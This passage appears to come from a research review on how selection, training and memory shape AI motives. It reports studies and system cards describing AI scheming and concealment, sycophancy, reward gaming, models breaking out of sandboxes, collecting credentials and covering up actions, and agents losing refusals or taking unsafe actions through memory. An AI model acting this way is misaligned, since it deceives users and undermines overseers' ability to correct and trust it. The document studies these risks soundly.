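odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Training on the test usually lowers the ratio on the right, but it could also raise the odds before the test. In MacDermott's example, the odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, giving even odds that a model that passes is aligned. If training on the test made it useless, with a ratio of 1, but raised the share of aligned models to 60%, the developer would be better off than with even odds. This might happen if the developer trained on the test early, while the model was too weak to fake its answers, and the good behaviour it learned lasted as it became more capable. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*,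 an essay on systems that check a model's written reasoning, likewise argues that training against a proxy for good behaviour can help produce that behaviour.

The dispute is about whether training changes a model's values or only its test results. MacDermott assumes that misaligned models that fail the tests are close to misaligned models that pass them. If so, training is likely to produce a model that conceals its misalignment. But an aligned model might also be nearby, so the assumption doesn't settle the dispute.

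### When repeated rejection becomes training

MacDermott's calculation requires developers to pick each new idea without using what they learned from testing earlier ones. In practice, developers learn from failures and change the next run. MacDermott acknowledges this and says that overfitting (getting better at the test without getting better at what it measures) still occurs, but is usually much less of a problem than when the test is part of training.

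Repairing models that fail, instead of replacing them, can close the gap. In the same example, 82 of 100 models fail at first, 81 of them misaligned. Suppose the developer keeps adjusting all 82 until they pass, and the one aligned model among them stays aligned. If every repair of a misaligned model only hides the problem, 10 of the 100 end up aligned, as many as before. If one in ten of these repairs changes the model's values, about 18 end up aligned. Repairing does as well as discarding only if about half of these repairs change the model's values.

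Keeping the test out of the automatic training process doesn't prevent this, because the developer can still adjust it by hand. Redwood Research warns that changes to training can make a model more inclined to game evaluations in general, or to avoid notice. It therefore recommends that developers work out why a change improved test results before relying on it.

Repeated failure is also evidence about the developer's ideas. The reply to MacDermott points out that a company's training ideas are unlikely to be independent, since they come from the same people and often involve similar methods. Suppose there is a 50% chance that half of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do, and the test is as accurate as before. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 75% chance of being aligned. If the first pass comes after five failures, the chance is only 19%, because the failures make it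 likely that none of the ideas work. A developer who reports only the model that passed therefore omits evidence needed to judge whether that model is aligned.

### Different motives can pass the same tests

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research set out the "behavioral selection model", which predicts what motives an AI system will have after training. Its unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the system that affects the system's behaviour. A pattern gains influence when training reinforces the behaviour it produces. As with the competing policies in Christiano's account, this counts as selection only if the unit is the pattern rather than the whole system.

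Someone using the model first draws a diagram of what leads a pattern to have influence after release. They then ask what the pattern would make the AI do, and how much those actions would strengthen the pattern. They combine the answer with how likely the pattern was to arise in the first place, because a strongly reinforced motive may still be unlikely if training rarely produces it.

Their example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for a good score from a second model that grades its work. If one of the tests contains an error, an agent that writes correct code will fail that test. An agent that writes in the expected wrong answer will earn more. Motives that match the developer's intentions are therefore not always the ones training reinforces most. Three kinds of motive could produce the behaviour that earns the most:

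- **Fitness-seekers** want reward, or influence after release, for its own sake.
- **Schemers** want something else in the long run, such as power, and try to get deployed because it helps them get it.
- **Mixed motives** are collections of narrower habits, such as making tests pass when coding and agreeing with users in conversation.

The three could behave identically during training and differently afterwards. A schemer might try to disable oversight once it has the chance, while an agent with mixed motives might just go on cheating on coding tests. A developer therefore can't tell how dangerous a model is by counting how often it cheats.

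Developers can tell some of the motives apart with what Redwood Research calls an "honest test". The developer truthfully offers the AI control of its own training on an isolated computer and watches whether it gives itself the maximum reward. An AI that cares only about its current reward should take it, even if it expects the developer to reject it as a result, while an AI that wants to be deployed should decline. The test works only if the AI believes the offer, and training against the test could teach it not to believe such offers.

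Selecting against easily detected motives can make other misaligned motives more common. Suppose that 60 of 100 candidates have the intended motives, 20 seek reward, and 20 seek deployment or long-term power. Honest tests and other checks reject 90% of the reward-seekers, 10% of those seeking deployment or power, and 5% of the well-intentioned ones. The misaligned share falls from 40% to 26%, but the share seeking deployment or power rises from 20% to 23%. Redwood Research worries that competition could make this worse. A company whose models keep failing may have to choose between releasing a visibly misaligned model, training away the warning signs, and falling behind its rivals.

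How often training produces each motive is much less certain. Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to always find the behaviour it would reinforce most strongly. Many current models probably finish training without trying some cheats that would have been rewarded, so training can't reinforce those cheats. What a model learns early may also matter, since a model that gets caught at one kind of cheating might never try a subtler version.

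Mallen later said that the original account left out reflection, meaning an AI's reasoning about what it should want, and that reflection might be the dominant cause of an AI's motives. If so, two AIs that received the same reinforcement in training could reason their way to different goals, and an AI's motives could also change after release. The behavioral selection model is therefore better at explaining why an AI that passes a test could have any of several motives than at predicting which one it has.

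### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that users had liked in testing but some of the company's own experts had doubted. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update came to be released.

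OpenAI often tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them in one model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had selected changes that each looked beneficial alone, but its early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

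The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare the results with those from the old one. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone, and it chose to launch.

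A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the company had trained the model partly on users' ratings, which were also among the test's measures. This is a commercial example of MacDermott's problem, that training on a signal makes it less useful as a check. The testers' impressions were vaguer but more independent of what the model had learned to do.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of a bad release could affect many of them.

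Training had made the new version sycophantic, and OpenAI spread the sycophancy by releasing it. Because OpenAI still had the earlier version, it could reverse the spread by rolling back, without changing either version's weights. Undoing a release can be harder once users have grown attached to a model, as many later did to GPT-4o.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception and poor reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. In the earlier arithmetic, this gives weight to traits that had little or none. OpenAI also said it would take testers' impressions more seriously, which matters for traits that nobody can yet measure.

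### What system cards reveal about release decisions

Developers' reports from 2026 describe release decisions that rely heavily on judgement. Anthropic says in the Mythos Preview card that the model scored near the maximum on many of the company's most concrete tests. A test can't help a developer choose between candidates that all get nearly full marks. The company was left with less certain evidence, such as performance trends and staff reports, which it calls "inherently subjective".

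Anthropic first released that model to its own employees, and was worried enough about its abilities to hold a 24-hour alignment review, the company's first, before making an early version widely available internally on 24 February 2026. According to *Overview*, a third-party summary of the card, earlier versions sometimes broke out of restricted environments, collected login credentials and covered up what they had done. The final version did these things much less often. The improvement could have come from further training, a better choice of snapshot, or both, and comparing the versions can't show which.

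Anthropic doesn't require every new release to improve on alignment. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reports that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in alignment tests. It also found that the new model was worse in some ways at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic handled most of this by changing the standing instructions on its website and left the training fixes for later models. The new instructions can protect people who use the website, but developers who build on the same weights with different instructions may not benefit.

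Some test results come from a different snapshot than the one the company releases. For Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic generally gave its expert testers an earlier snapshot without the usual safeguards, because refusals could otherwise hide what the model could do. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, dates its observations of a Mythos 5.2 snapshot it calls "Model 3 Early" to 23 September, and Anthropic released the model on 9 November. An early snapshot may be a good guide to the released model's abilities, but it is a weaker guide to its values if later training is meant to change them.

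The same card says that Anthropic bases its decision about a model's level of risk on the release candidate and on trends across earlier snapshots. Considering trends makes a single lucky result less likely to determine the decision. But a judgment that a candidate is safe enough doesn't explain why the company preferred it to another. To estimate how far selection shifted an unmeasured trait, an outsider would need to know how many candidates the company compared, how much they varied and what it ranked them by.

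Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews system cards in detail, says in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic assesses the most serious risks by gathering a lot of data and then going by overall impression. Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research.

A developer can also find a model useful enough to keep without releasing it to the public. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes two internal models that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. One was broadly similar to Mythos 5, and the company didn't expect to deploy it widely even among its own staff. The other was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but Anthropic intended it only for internal use. Both would have a population share of zero in a survey of public products, although the second might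 be doing much of the work on their successors.

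## Simulations of competition between AI systems

Outsiders seldom learn how many models a company compared before a release, or why users left one assistant for another. Simulations avoid this problem because researchers define the population themselves. A typical simulation has a set of fixed types, a payoff for each, and a copying rule that makes types with higher payoffs more common. A type might be a model, a set of instructions or a strategy for a game. It can react to other players' moves during a game, but it doesn't learn from one game to the next.

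Many simulations use the same copying rule, known as the Fermi rule. A user compares payoffs with a randomly chosen peer and then copies that peer's type with this probability:

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (peer's payoff − own payoff)))

The number β sets the strength of selection. If β is 1 and payoffs run from 0 to 1, a user has a 50% chance of copying a peer who earned the same amount, a 52.5% chance of copying one who earned 0.1 more, and a 73% chance of copying one who earned 1 more, the largest possible gap. When β is very large, users almost always copy peers who earned more and almost never copy peers who earned less.

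These simulations isolate selection from value change within individual systems because the types never change, even when users switch between them. Most also include mutation, which occasionally gives a member of the population a random type. Mutation can bring back a type that has died out, but it adds new variants only if the random type can be one the population has never contained.

### Selfish AI at a price

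In *Norms for Beneficial A.I*, an early example, Fernandes, Santos and Lopes (2020) simulated whether 500 individuals playing random two-player games would adopt AI. Individuals without AI saw distorted payoffs, while AI systems had access to the true payoffs and could predict what an unaided opponent would do.

Individuals could adopt any of four types of AI. Against unaided opponents, a selfish AI maximised its owner's payoff, a utilitarian AI maximised the two players' combined payoff, and a "human conscious" AI tried to leave opponents no worse off on average than a human player would have. The fourth type played the standard game-theoretic equilibrium.

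At the start, 90% of the population had no AI. Adopting it required a payoff of at least 37 units, a quarter of the 149-unit average in a world without AI. The population settled at 54% using selfish AI and 46% using none, whose payoffs were now too low for them to switch. Adopters averaged 370 units and non-adopters −104. The overall average was therefore about 152, close to the average without AI, so selfish AI had mostly moved wealth from non-adopters to adopters.

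When Fernandes and colleagues removed the price, selfish AI reached 89%. Inequality fell slightly below its original level because there were almost no people without AI left to exploit, and the average payoff was again about 150. A population that used only utilitarian AI would have averaged 378, but utilitarian AI never spread because its owners could do better by abandoning it.

The result also depended on which types of AI were available. When the human-conscious AI was the only choice, about 40% of the population adopted it, and both adopters and non-adopters earned more than they did without AI. Selfish AI won the open competition partly because nobody could refuse to deal with a known exploiter. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that reputations could change this.

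### Selecting models by test score

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates a population of models in which test results determine which models have descendants. Each model is a collection of "beliefs", meaning pieces of information that affect its behaviour. A belief has a test signal, which is how good it looks to an evaluator, and a true value, which is how much good or harm it does in the world. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative.

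Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's fitness is the average signal of the activated beliefs, weighted by how strongly the question activates them. True value has no direct effect on fitness. The simulation uses a softmax rule to pick parents, choosing each model with probability proportional to exp(β × test score). If two models' scores differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one is 1.1 times as likely to be chosen when β is 1, and 4.5 times as likely when β is 15.

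Eicher added realism in five levels:

- **Level 0** copies models exactly and varies one setting at a time, either β or the correlation between signal and value.
- **Level 1** varies both settings together.
- **Level 2** draws beliefs from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive.
- **Level 3** adds mutation, and questions that tend to activate similar beliefs together.
- **Level 4** adds tests that change over time and evaluators that improve.

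At level 0, as the correlation between signal and value rose from 0 to 1, the average true value rose from −0.03 to 0.40 and the deceptive share of beliefs fell from 35% to zero. Selection strength (β) had little effect on the final value, which stayed between 0.17 and 0.23 at every β tested. Without mutation, selection can only spread what the starting population contains, so a higher β mainly brought the population to its final state sooner.

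Selection still made deception more common when the test was uninformative. With a correlation of zero, a quarter of all possible beliefs are deceptive. Selection removes beliefs that look bad, and half of those that look good are harmful, which is how the deceptive share could rise to 35%.

At level 2, benign beliefs have an average value of 0.7 and deceptive beliefs −0.7, but both have an average signal of 0.7, so the test can't distinguish the two clusters. When 10% of the available beliefs were deceptive, 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive.

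The 10% and 32% figures measure different things, so they don't show that deception tripled. The 10% is the share of beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, while the 32% is the share of all beliefs with a positive signal and a negative value, including some from the neutral cluster. If signal and value vary independently within each cluster, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other 90% of beliefs are split evenly between benign and neutral, about 24% of beliefs would count as deceptive by the second measure before any selection took place.

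Mutation at level 3 replaces some of a new model's beliefs with random ones from the whole pool. At the strongest setting, β = 15, the final test score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without. True value did not improve, and with mutation it fell from −0.058 at β = 1 to −0.083 at β = 15.

The slip in true value may be due to chance. In one set of level 2 runs, true value had a standard deviation of 0.125 from run to run. If the level 3 runs varied as much, the difference between two averages of 50 runs would have a standard error of 0.025, as large as the slip. The large rise in test scores with no gain in value is much firmer evidence. That result also follows from how Eicher set up the clusters. If all three are equally common, the covariance between their average signals and values is only −0.01, so selecting for the signal barely changes value.

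At level 4, Eicher compared several changes with a baseline without them. Adapting the test to target common deceptive beliefs, alone, lowered true value by 0.060. Improving the evaluators by raising the correlation between signal and value over time cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores by 0.101. Mutation alone raised test scores by 0.150.

Only the combination of all three changes raised true value (by 0.122) and cut the deceptive share (by 8.7 points) without lowering test scores. Eicher's conclusion describes this as an improvement on all three measures, but test scores stayed about the same as in the baseline. Eicher also did not test the changes in pairs, so mutation and better evaluators might be enough without the third.

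The programmer sets how closely the signal tracks value, so it is unsurprising that a better test helps. The result on mutation is more useful. Mutation produced more variants to select from whether or not the test was becoming more accurate, but the extra variety improved the models' true value only when it was.

### Copying more successful users

Users also decide which AI systems spread. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users whose assistants play games on their behalf. The assistants use Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote 512 "Collective" and 512 "Selfish" strategies for every game, following instructions with words such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic", and then turned each strategy into a computer program.

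The three games put a player's own interest in conflict with the group's:

- **Public goods.** The game doubles every unit that players contribute and shares the total equally. A contributor gets back half of each unit given in a group of four, but only about 3% of it in a group of 64.
- **Collective risk.** Everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes. Players who don't contribute keep an extra unit either way.
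- **Common pool.** Players take either a modest share or a double share of a resource that regrows. If everyone takes a double share in the same round, the resource is gone for good.

In each generation, users play four games of 20 rounds. Each user then compares payoffs with one random peer and may copy that peer's model and attitude under the Fermi rule, with β = 1. Users can't see the peer's exact strategy, so a user who switches draws a new one from the matching set. Mutation gives each user's model and attitude a 0.25% chance of changing at random. Willis and colleagues ran each simulation for 2,000 generations, repeated it 100 times and averaged the last 100 generations. In the table, welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

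| Game | Group size | Users with Collective assistants | Welfare | Most common combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, Selfish (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, Selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, Selfish (38%) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, Selfish (80%) |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, Collective (43%) |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, Selfish (38%) |

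Without selection, about half the users would have Collective assistants. Groups of 64 ended far below that share in every game. Small groups did better partly because some consisted entirely of Collective assistants by chance, and others copied their successful members. If half of all users have Collective assistants, one in 16 groups of four will have only Collective assistants, compared with about one in 18 quintillion groups of 64.

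These figures depend on how readily users copy success. In groups of 64, Collective assistants kept 23% to 36% of users when Willis and colleagues lowered β to 0.25, but only 3% to 6% when they raised it to 4. Having users play 16 games per generation instead of four made little difference.

The label "Selfish" also does not reliably predict how much harm an assistant does. In the common pool game with groups of four, raising β to 4 cut the Collective share to 12%, yet welfare rose to 94%. Gemini's Selfish strategies had gained 87% of users, and in small groups they took little enough of the resource to preserve it.

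The researchers asked the models for selfish strategies, and mutation could only bring back one of the original six combinations of model and attitude, so selfishness didn't evolve from something more benign in this simulation. The results support Hendrycks's premise that selfish traits can help a system spread, in the case of large groups of anonymous agents. They provide no evidence on whether competition would produce assistants more selfish than any in the starting population.

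### How the rules of the game change the winner

Cooperative strategies usually do better when players meet the same opponent repeatedly. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) simulated populations of 12 agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, and each match lasted 1,000 rounds.

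Starting from equal numbers, the aggressive type took over in between 2% and 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The 2% result came from GPT-5.4 Mini with the plainest prompt, although the same model's Selfish strategies had come to dominate two of the three games in groups of 64. A likely reason for the difference is that a player can punish a single partner who defects, but can't single out one free-rider in an anonymous group. Zúñiga Bolívar notes the conflict with Willis's results and suggests two other possible causes, the copying rule and the population size.

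Mistakes removed most of the cooperators' advantage. In runs where eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and 10% of moves flipped at random, the aggressive type won between 52% and 77% of the time. Chance alone would have given 67%, so these runs don't show that selection generally favoured aggression.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) also found that results depended on the game. Its simulations started with equal numbers of three types of agent, all running on the model Kimi-K2. Agents that simply maximised their payoff dominated in the Coin Game, which requires reasoning about space and time. Cooperative agents did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, possibly because simple tit-for-tat strategies work there.

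Population size can matter even when group size stays the same. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play a collective-risk game directly, without writing strategies first, and used the measured payoffs to simulate selection. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If total contributions fall short of 120 units, a catastrophe may destroy everyone's savings.

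One of the models, Qwen3-235B, typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If one player gives 18 units in this way and the other five give 20 each, the group misses its target by 2. With a 90% chance of catastrophe, the player who held back can expect to keep 2.2 units and the others 2.0. Everyone would have kept 20 if that player had contributed the last 2 units. Holding back therefore leaves the player nearly 18 units worse off on average, but still with more than anyone else in the group.

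Selection favoured Qwen3-235B when those six players were the whole population. At a 90% risk, groups reached the target in 47% of games after selection, compared with 76% if the model had been picked at random. When the risk was moderate or high, selection in a population of 30 that mixed at random into groups of six instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share. The favoured model changed at a population of only seven or eight agents. Huynh and colleagues also found that the winner could change under weak selection or when they removed one of the models, so the result is not a general ranking of the five.

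### Separating selection from biased copying

In some simulations, new agents write their own strategies after reading those of successful predecessors. This can produce behaviour that the first generation never showed, but it makes the cause of a trend harder to identify.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) have groups of 12 agents play the Donor Game, in which an agent decides how much of its money to give to a partner, who receives double the amount. Agents never meet the same partner twice, but they see how each partner recently treated others. After 12 rounds, the richest half survive, and six new agents write strategies based on the survivors' advice. This repeats for ten generations.

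The results depended heavily on which model the agents used. Average wealth, the measure of cooperation, rose over the generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little for Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell in all five runs for GPT-4o. Claude's results also depended on starting conditions. Its agents failed to build cooperation in two of five runs, where the first generation gave an average of 44% and 47% of its money. In the three successful runs, the first generation gave between 50% and 54%.

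Selection may not explain all of Claude's improvement. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If Claude tends to make any strategy more generous when rewriting it, generosity would rise even if survival were random. That part of the rise would belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't rule out this possibility.

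Pilgrim and colleagues later checked for this kind of bias by removing agents at random from one group in their arithmetic market. Accuracy in that group rose about half as much as in the market that fined wrong answers. If that rise wasn't just chance, the way the model rewrote instructions could account for about half of the gain under fines.

The agents' ancestry gives clearer evidence of selection in the market that charged for text. In eight of its ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. This never happened when the researchers removed agents at random, even though turnover was almost the same.

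### From generations to years

None of these simulations measures real adoption. Payoffs come from games or invented test scores, and a generation doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time. Willis and colleagues say their results indicate where selection pushes a population, but not how long a real population would take to get there.

That time could vary widely. Suppose a selfish assistant earns its users 0.1 more than a cooperative one on a scale from 0 to 1, and users follow the Fermi rule with β at 1. Ignoring chance and mutation, the selfish assistant would grow from 1% of users to half in about 92 generations. That takes less than two years if users compare assistants every week, nearly eight years if they compare them every month, and about 77 years if only a tenth of users reconsider in any month.

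Which assistant spreads could also depend on factors that Willis and colleagues leave out, including brand loyalty, switching costs and anything else users value besides their payoff in the game. If the selfish assistant's subscription cost its users the equivalent of 0.15 more on the same scale, the cooperative assistant would spread instead.

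## Experiments on systems that change through memory and learning

Experiments on within-system change study one system at a time, without competition between systems. Researchers let the system train, keep notes or rewrite its own instructions, then compare its behaviour before and after. The within-system term of the Price equation therefore accounts for the whole change in behaviour.

The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) sorts agents' memory by where experience is stored: in the text the model is reading, in its internal state as it runs, in an outside store, or in its weights. An outside store can hold notes about the past, or tools and rules that the agent wrote for itself. The table lists notes separately from tools and rules because they fail in different ways, and it counts the internal state as part of the running context.

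| What changes | How long the change lasts | How behaviour can shift with no rival |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until further training, or a return to an earlier copy | Training for one skill weakens a habit it doesn't reward |
| Stored memory | Across conversations, until someone edits the notes | The agent repeats what earned praise, or applies a note where it doesn't belong |
| Self-written tools and instructions | Across tasks, until the next rewrite | A shortcut that suited one task becomes a standing rule |
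| Running context | Until the conversation ends | Earlier text pulls later answers towards it |

Changes to weights are the hardest to correct because training spreads the effects of an experience across the weights, where they are difficult to find or delete. A bad note in the system's memory is easier to correct because it is a line of text.

### Training on self-made problems

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for unintended harm in agents that improve themselves. One case was Absolute-Zero, a method in which a single model invents coding problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Before and after this training, they gave models standard safety tests, made up mostly of harmful requests. Every model gave fewer safe responses afterwards. In a 200-step run with a test every ten steps, the number of safe responses fell gradually.

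The training rewarded working code and presumably never rewarded refusing a request, so the habit of refusing could fade as the weights changed for other reasons, even if the self-made problems contained nothing harmful. Some of these were base models, which developers haven't yet trained to act as assistants, so their refusals were probably already weak. But the same thing happened to SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

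### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news stories. For each item, a model wrote more than one version, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

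They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to flag harmful content. The table gives some of the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and type of harm | Model | Gain in win rate | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
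| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also became more populist in campaign statements and more likely to encourage unsafe behaviour on social media. The gains in persuasion extended beyond simulated customers to human judges, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56% of 925 comparisons.

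Most of the harmful rates are low, and some of the differences are small. Qwen's misrepresentation rose from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to 13, which could easily be chance, but its social media disinformation rose from about 17 posts to 49, which almost certainly wasn't. Llama's social media disinformation fell. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and its election figures come from different models.

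El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, but not with models trained on randomly chosen pitches. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half while its win rate changed by only 0.08 points, so the extra misrepresentation brought almost no sales. A control trained on random pitches would have been useful because, if its misrepresentation rose as much, the audience's preferences wouldn't be the cause.

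Competition here changes a model through learning rather than replacing it. The competing pitches come from the same model, and the winning pitch becomes training data for it. No company loses customers to another, and a retailer with no competitors could get the same result by training a model on its own customers' choices. In a market of frozen models, the same audience could make deception more common only by switching to a more deceptive model. As in the reinforcement learning that Soubki and colleagues studied, the process counts as selection only if the unit being selected is a single answer, which here is a pitch.

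### Learning the wrong lesson from experience

Saved notes can change an agent's behavior a lot even when its weights stay frozen. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on a set of software problems for three rounds and save summaries of its strategies. They then asked it to write malicious code. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the summaries and 54.4% with them. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In about a quarter of cases with the summaries, the agent neither refused nor did what the attacker wanted.

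In another experiment, the researchers wrote the memories themselves, preparing 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the feedback they had earned. Seven leading models never behaved unsafely in these cases without the record. With it, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had earned good feedback before, at the expense of the user or the business, more than 60% of the time. In one case, a user had been shot, and the medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

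Those figures measure how susceptible the models are to such memories, not how often agents collect them. The researchers also let a customer-service agent build up its own memory over 100 simulated conversations, testing it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The experiment shows that an agent with memory can change abruptly, which the models in the self-training run did not, but with one agent and ten queries it is weak evidence of how common such collapses are.

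### Harmless memories in the wrong place

An accurate, seemingly harmless memory can make an agent's choices worse. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built 105 scenarios in which an agent chooses settings for a professional task, such as merging a large product catalogue. They ran each scenario with no memories, with neutral memories about the user's private life, and with memories that revealed a trait such as impatience or thrift. A user who skims novels, for instance, may be impatient but hasn't asked for a quick check of the catalogue instead of a thorough one.

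The study measured the share of critical settings that changed from the value they had without memories to a worse one. Across eight models, this share was between 5% and 12% with neutral memories and between 38% and 83% with biased memories.

Even a minority of biased memories could have a large effect. In the 21 scenarios about impatience, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 7% when all the memories were neutral, 88% when a quarter were biased and 89% when all were biased. GPT-5.4's rate rose more gradually, reaching only 31% when every memory was biased. GPT-5.4 scored 48% on these scenarios in the main experiment, so its exact rate is uncertain, but the difference between the two models is large.

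These scenarios are worst cases by design. An AI system revised them over several attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible, and the memories often shared words with the tool's settings. When Dabas and colleagues swapped in memories written for other scenarios, the excess drift over neutral memories shrank by 15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 59% for GPT-5.4. They say the benchmark doesn't estimate how often drift happens in ordinary use. But real tools can have the same weakness. An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 public tools as vulnerable, and the researchers induced drift in 42 of the 50 flagged tools they tried, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged ones.

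### How a mild preference hardens

Many memory systems save space by summarising old notes, then summarising the summaries. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this can distort a memory, using the example of a user who says "I like mild spicy food". A summary turns this into "likes spicy food", and a later one into "loves very spicy food". The agent then recommends ghost pepper wings. The user's taste never changed, but the small errors in each summary added up.

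This is a made-up illustration, not an experiment. Lam and colleagues also show that if each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the total error after *T* rewrites is at most *T* × ε. With an error of 0.01 per rewrite, the total after 100 rewrites could reach 1.0, but only if every error went in the same direction. If errors were equally likely to strengthen or weaken a preference, the typical total would be nearer 0.1, because most would cancel. Hardening therefore depends on a bias in how the model summarises. Such a bias is plausible, since short summaries tend to drop words like "mild" and "sometimes".

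Dabas and colleagues tested three widely used memory systems and found that they often stored a preference without the personal context it came from, so that a remark about private life read like a general instruction. Yet the two models tested with these systems drifted somewhat less than when they saw every memory in full, so the loss of detail did not increase drift overall.

There is little direct evidence that memories distort facts. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) describes a method for removing ambiguity from memories before storing them, and tests it in a pilot with 176 stored items and models from three families. The pilot found no effect on factual drift, and found one on emotional consistency only before correcting for the number of comparisons. It compared models that read the same memory, so it doesn't rule out memories hardening when they are summarized repeatedly.

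### Rules and tools that agents write for themselves

An agent can also save a procedure that worked and reuse it later. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a failure in which the saved version keeps the steps but omits the condition that made them safe. An agent might also save an unsafe procedure under a harmless-sounding label such as "monitoring", then follow it when a user asks for real monitoring.

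In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of saved procedures that contain nothing harmful. They tested five models on three benchmarks, with and without instructions distilled from successful, legitimate tasks. With the instructions, accuracy on legitimate tasks rose by 10.3 percentage points on average, and the share of harmful requests on which the agent took an unsafe action also rose by 10.3 points. In one example, an agent that had refused to microwave a mobile phone put it in and switched the microwave on, even though it recognised the danger.

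Refining the procedures made this worse. Over 100 rounds of revision, accuracy rose by a further 9.6 points on average and unsafe actions by 4.9 points. The revisions were guided only by results on legitimate tasks, with no feedback about safety, so the process did not penalize changes that made harmful requests easier to carry out.

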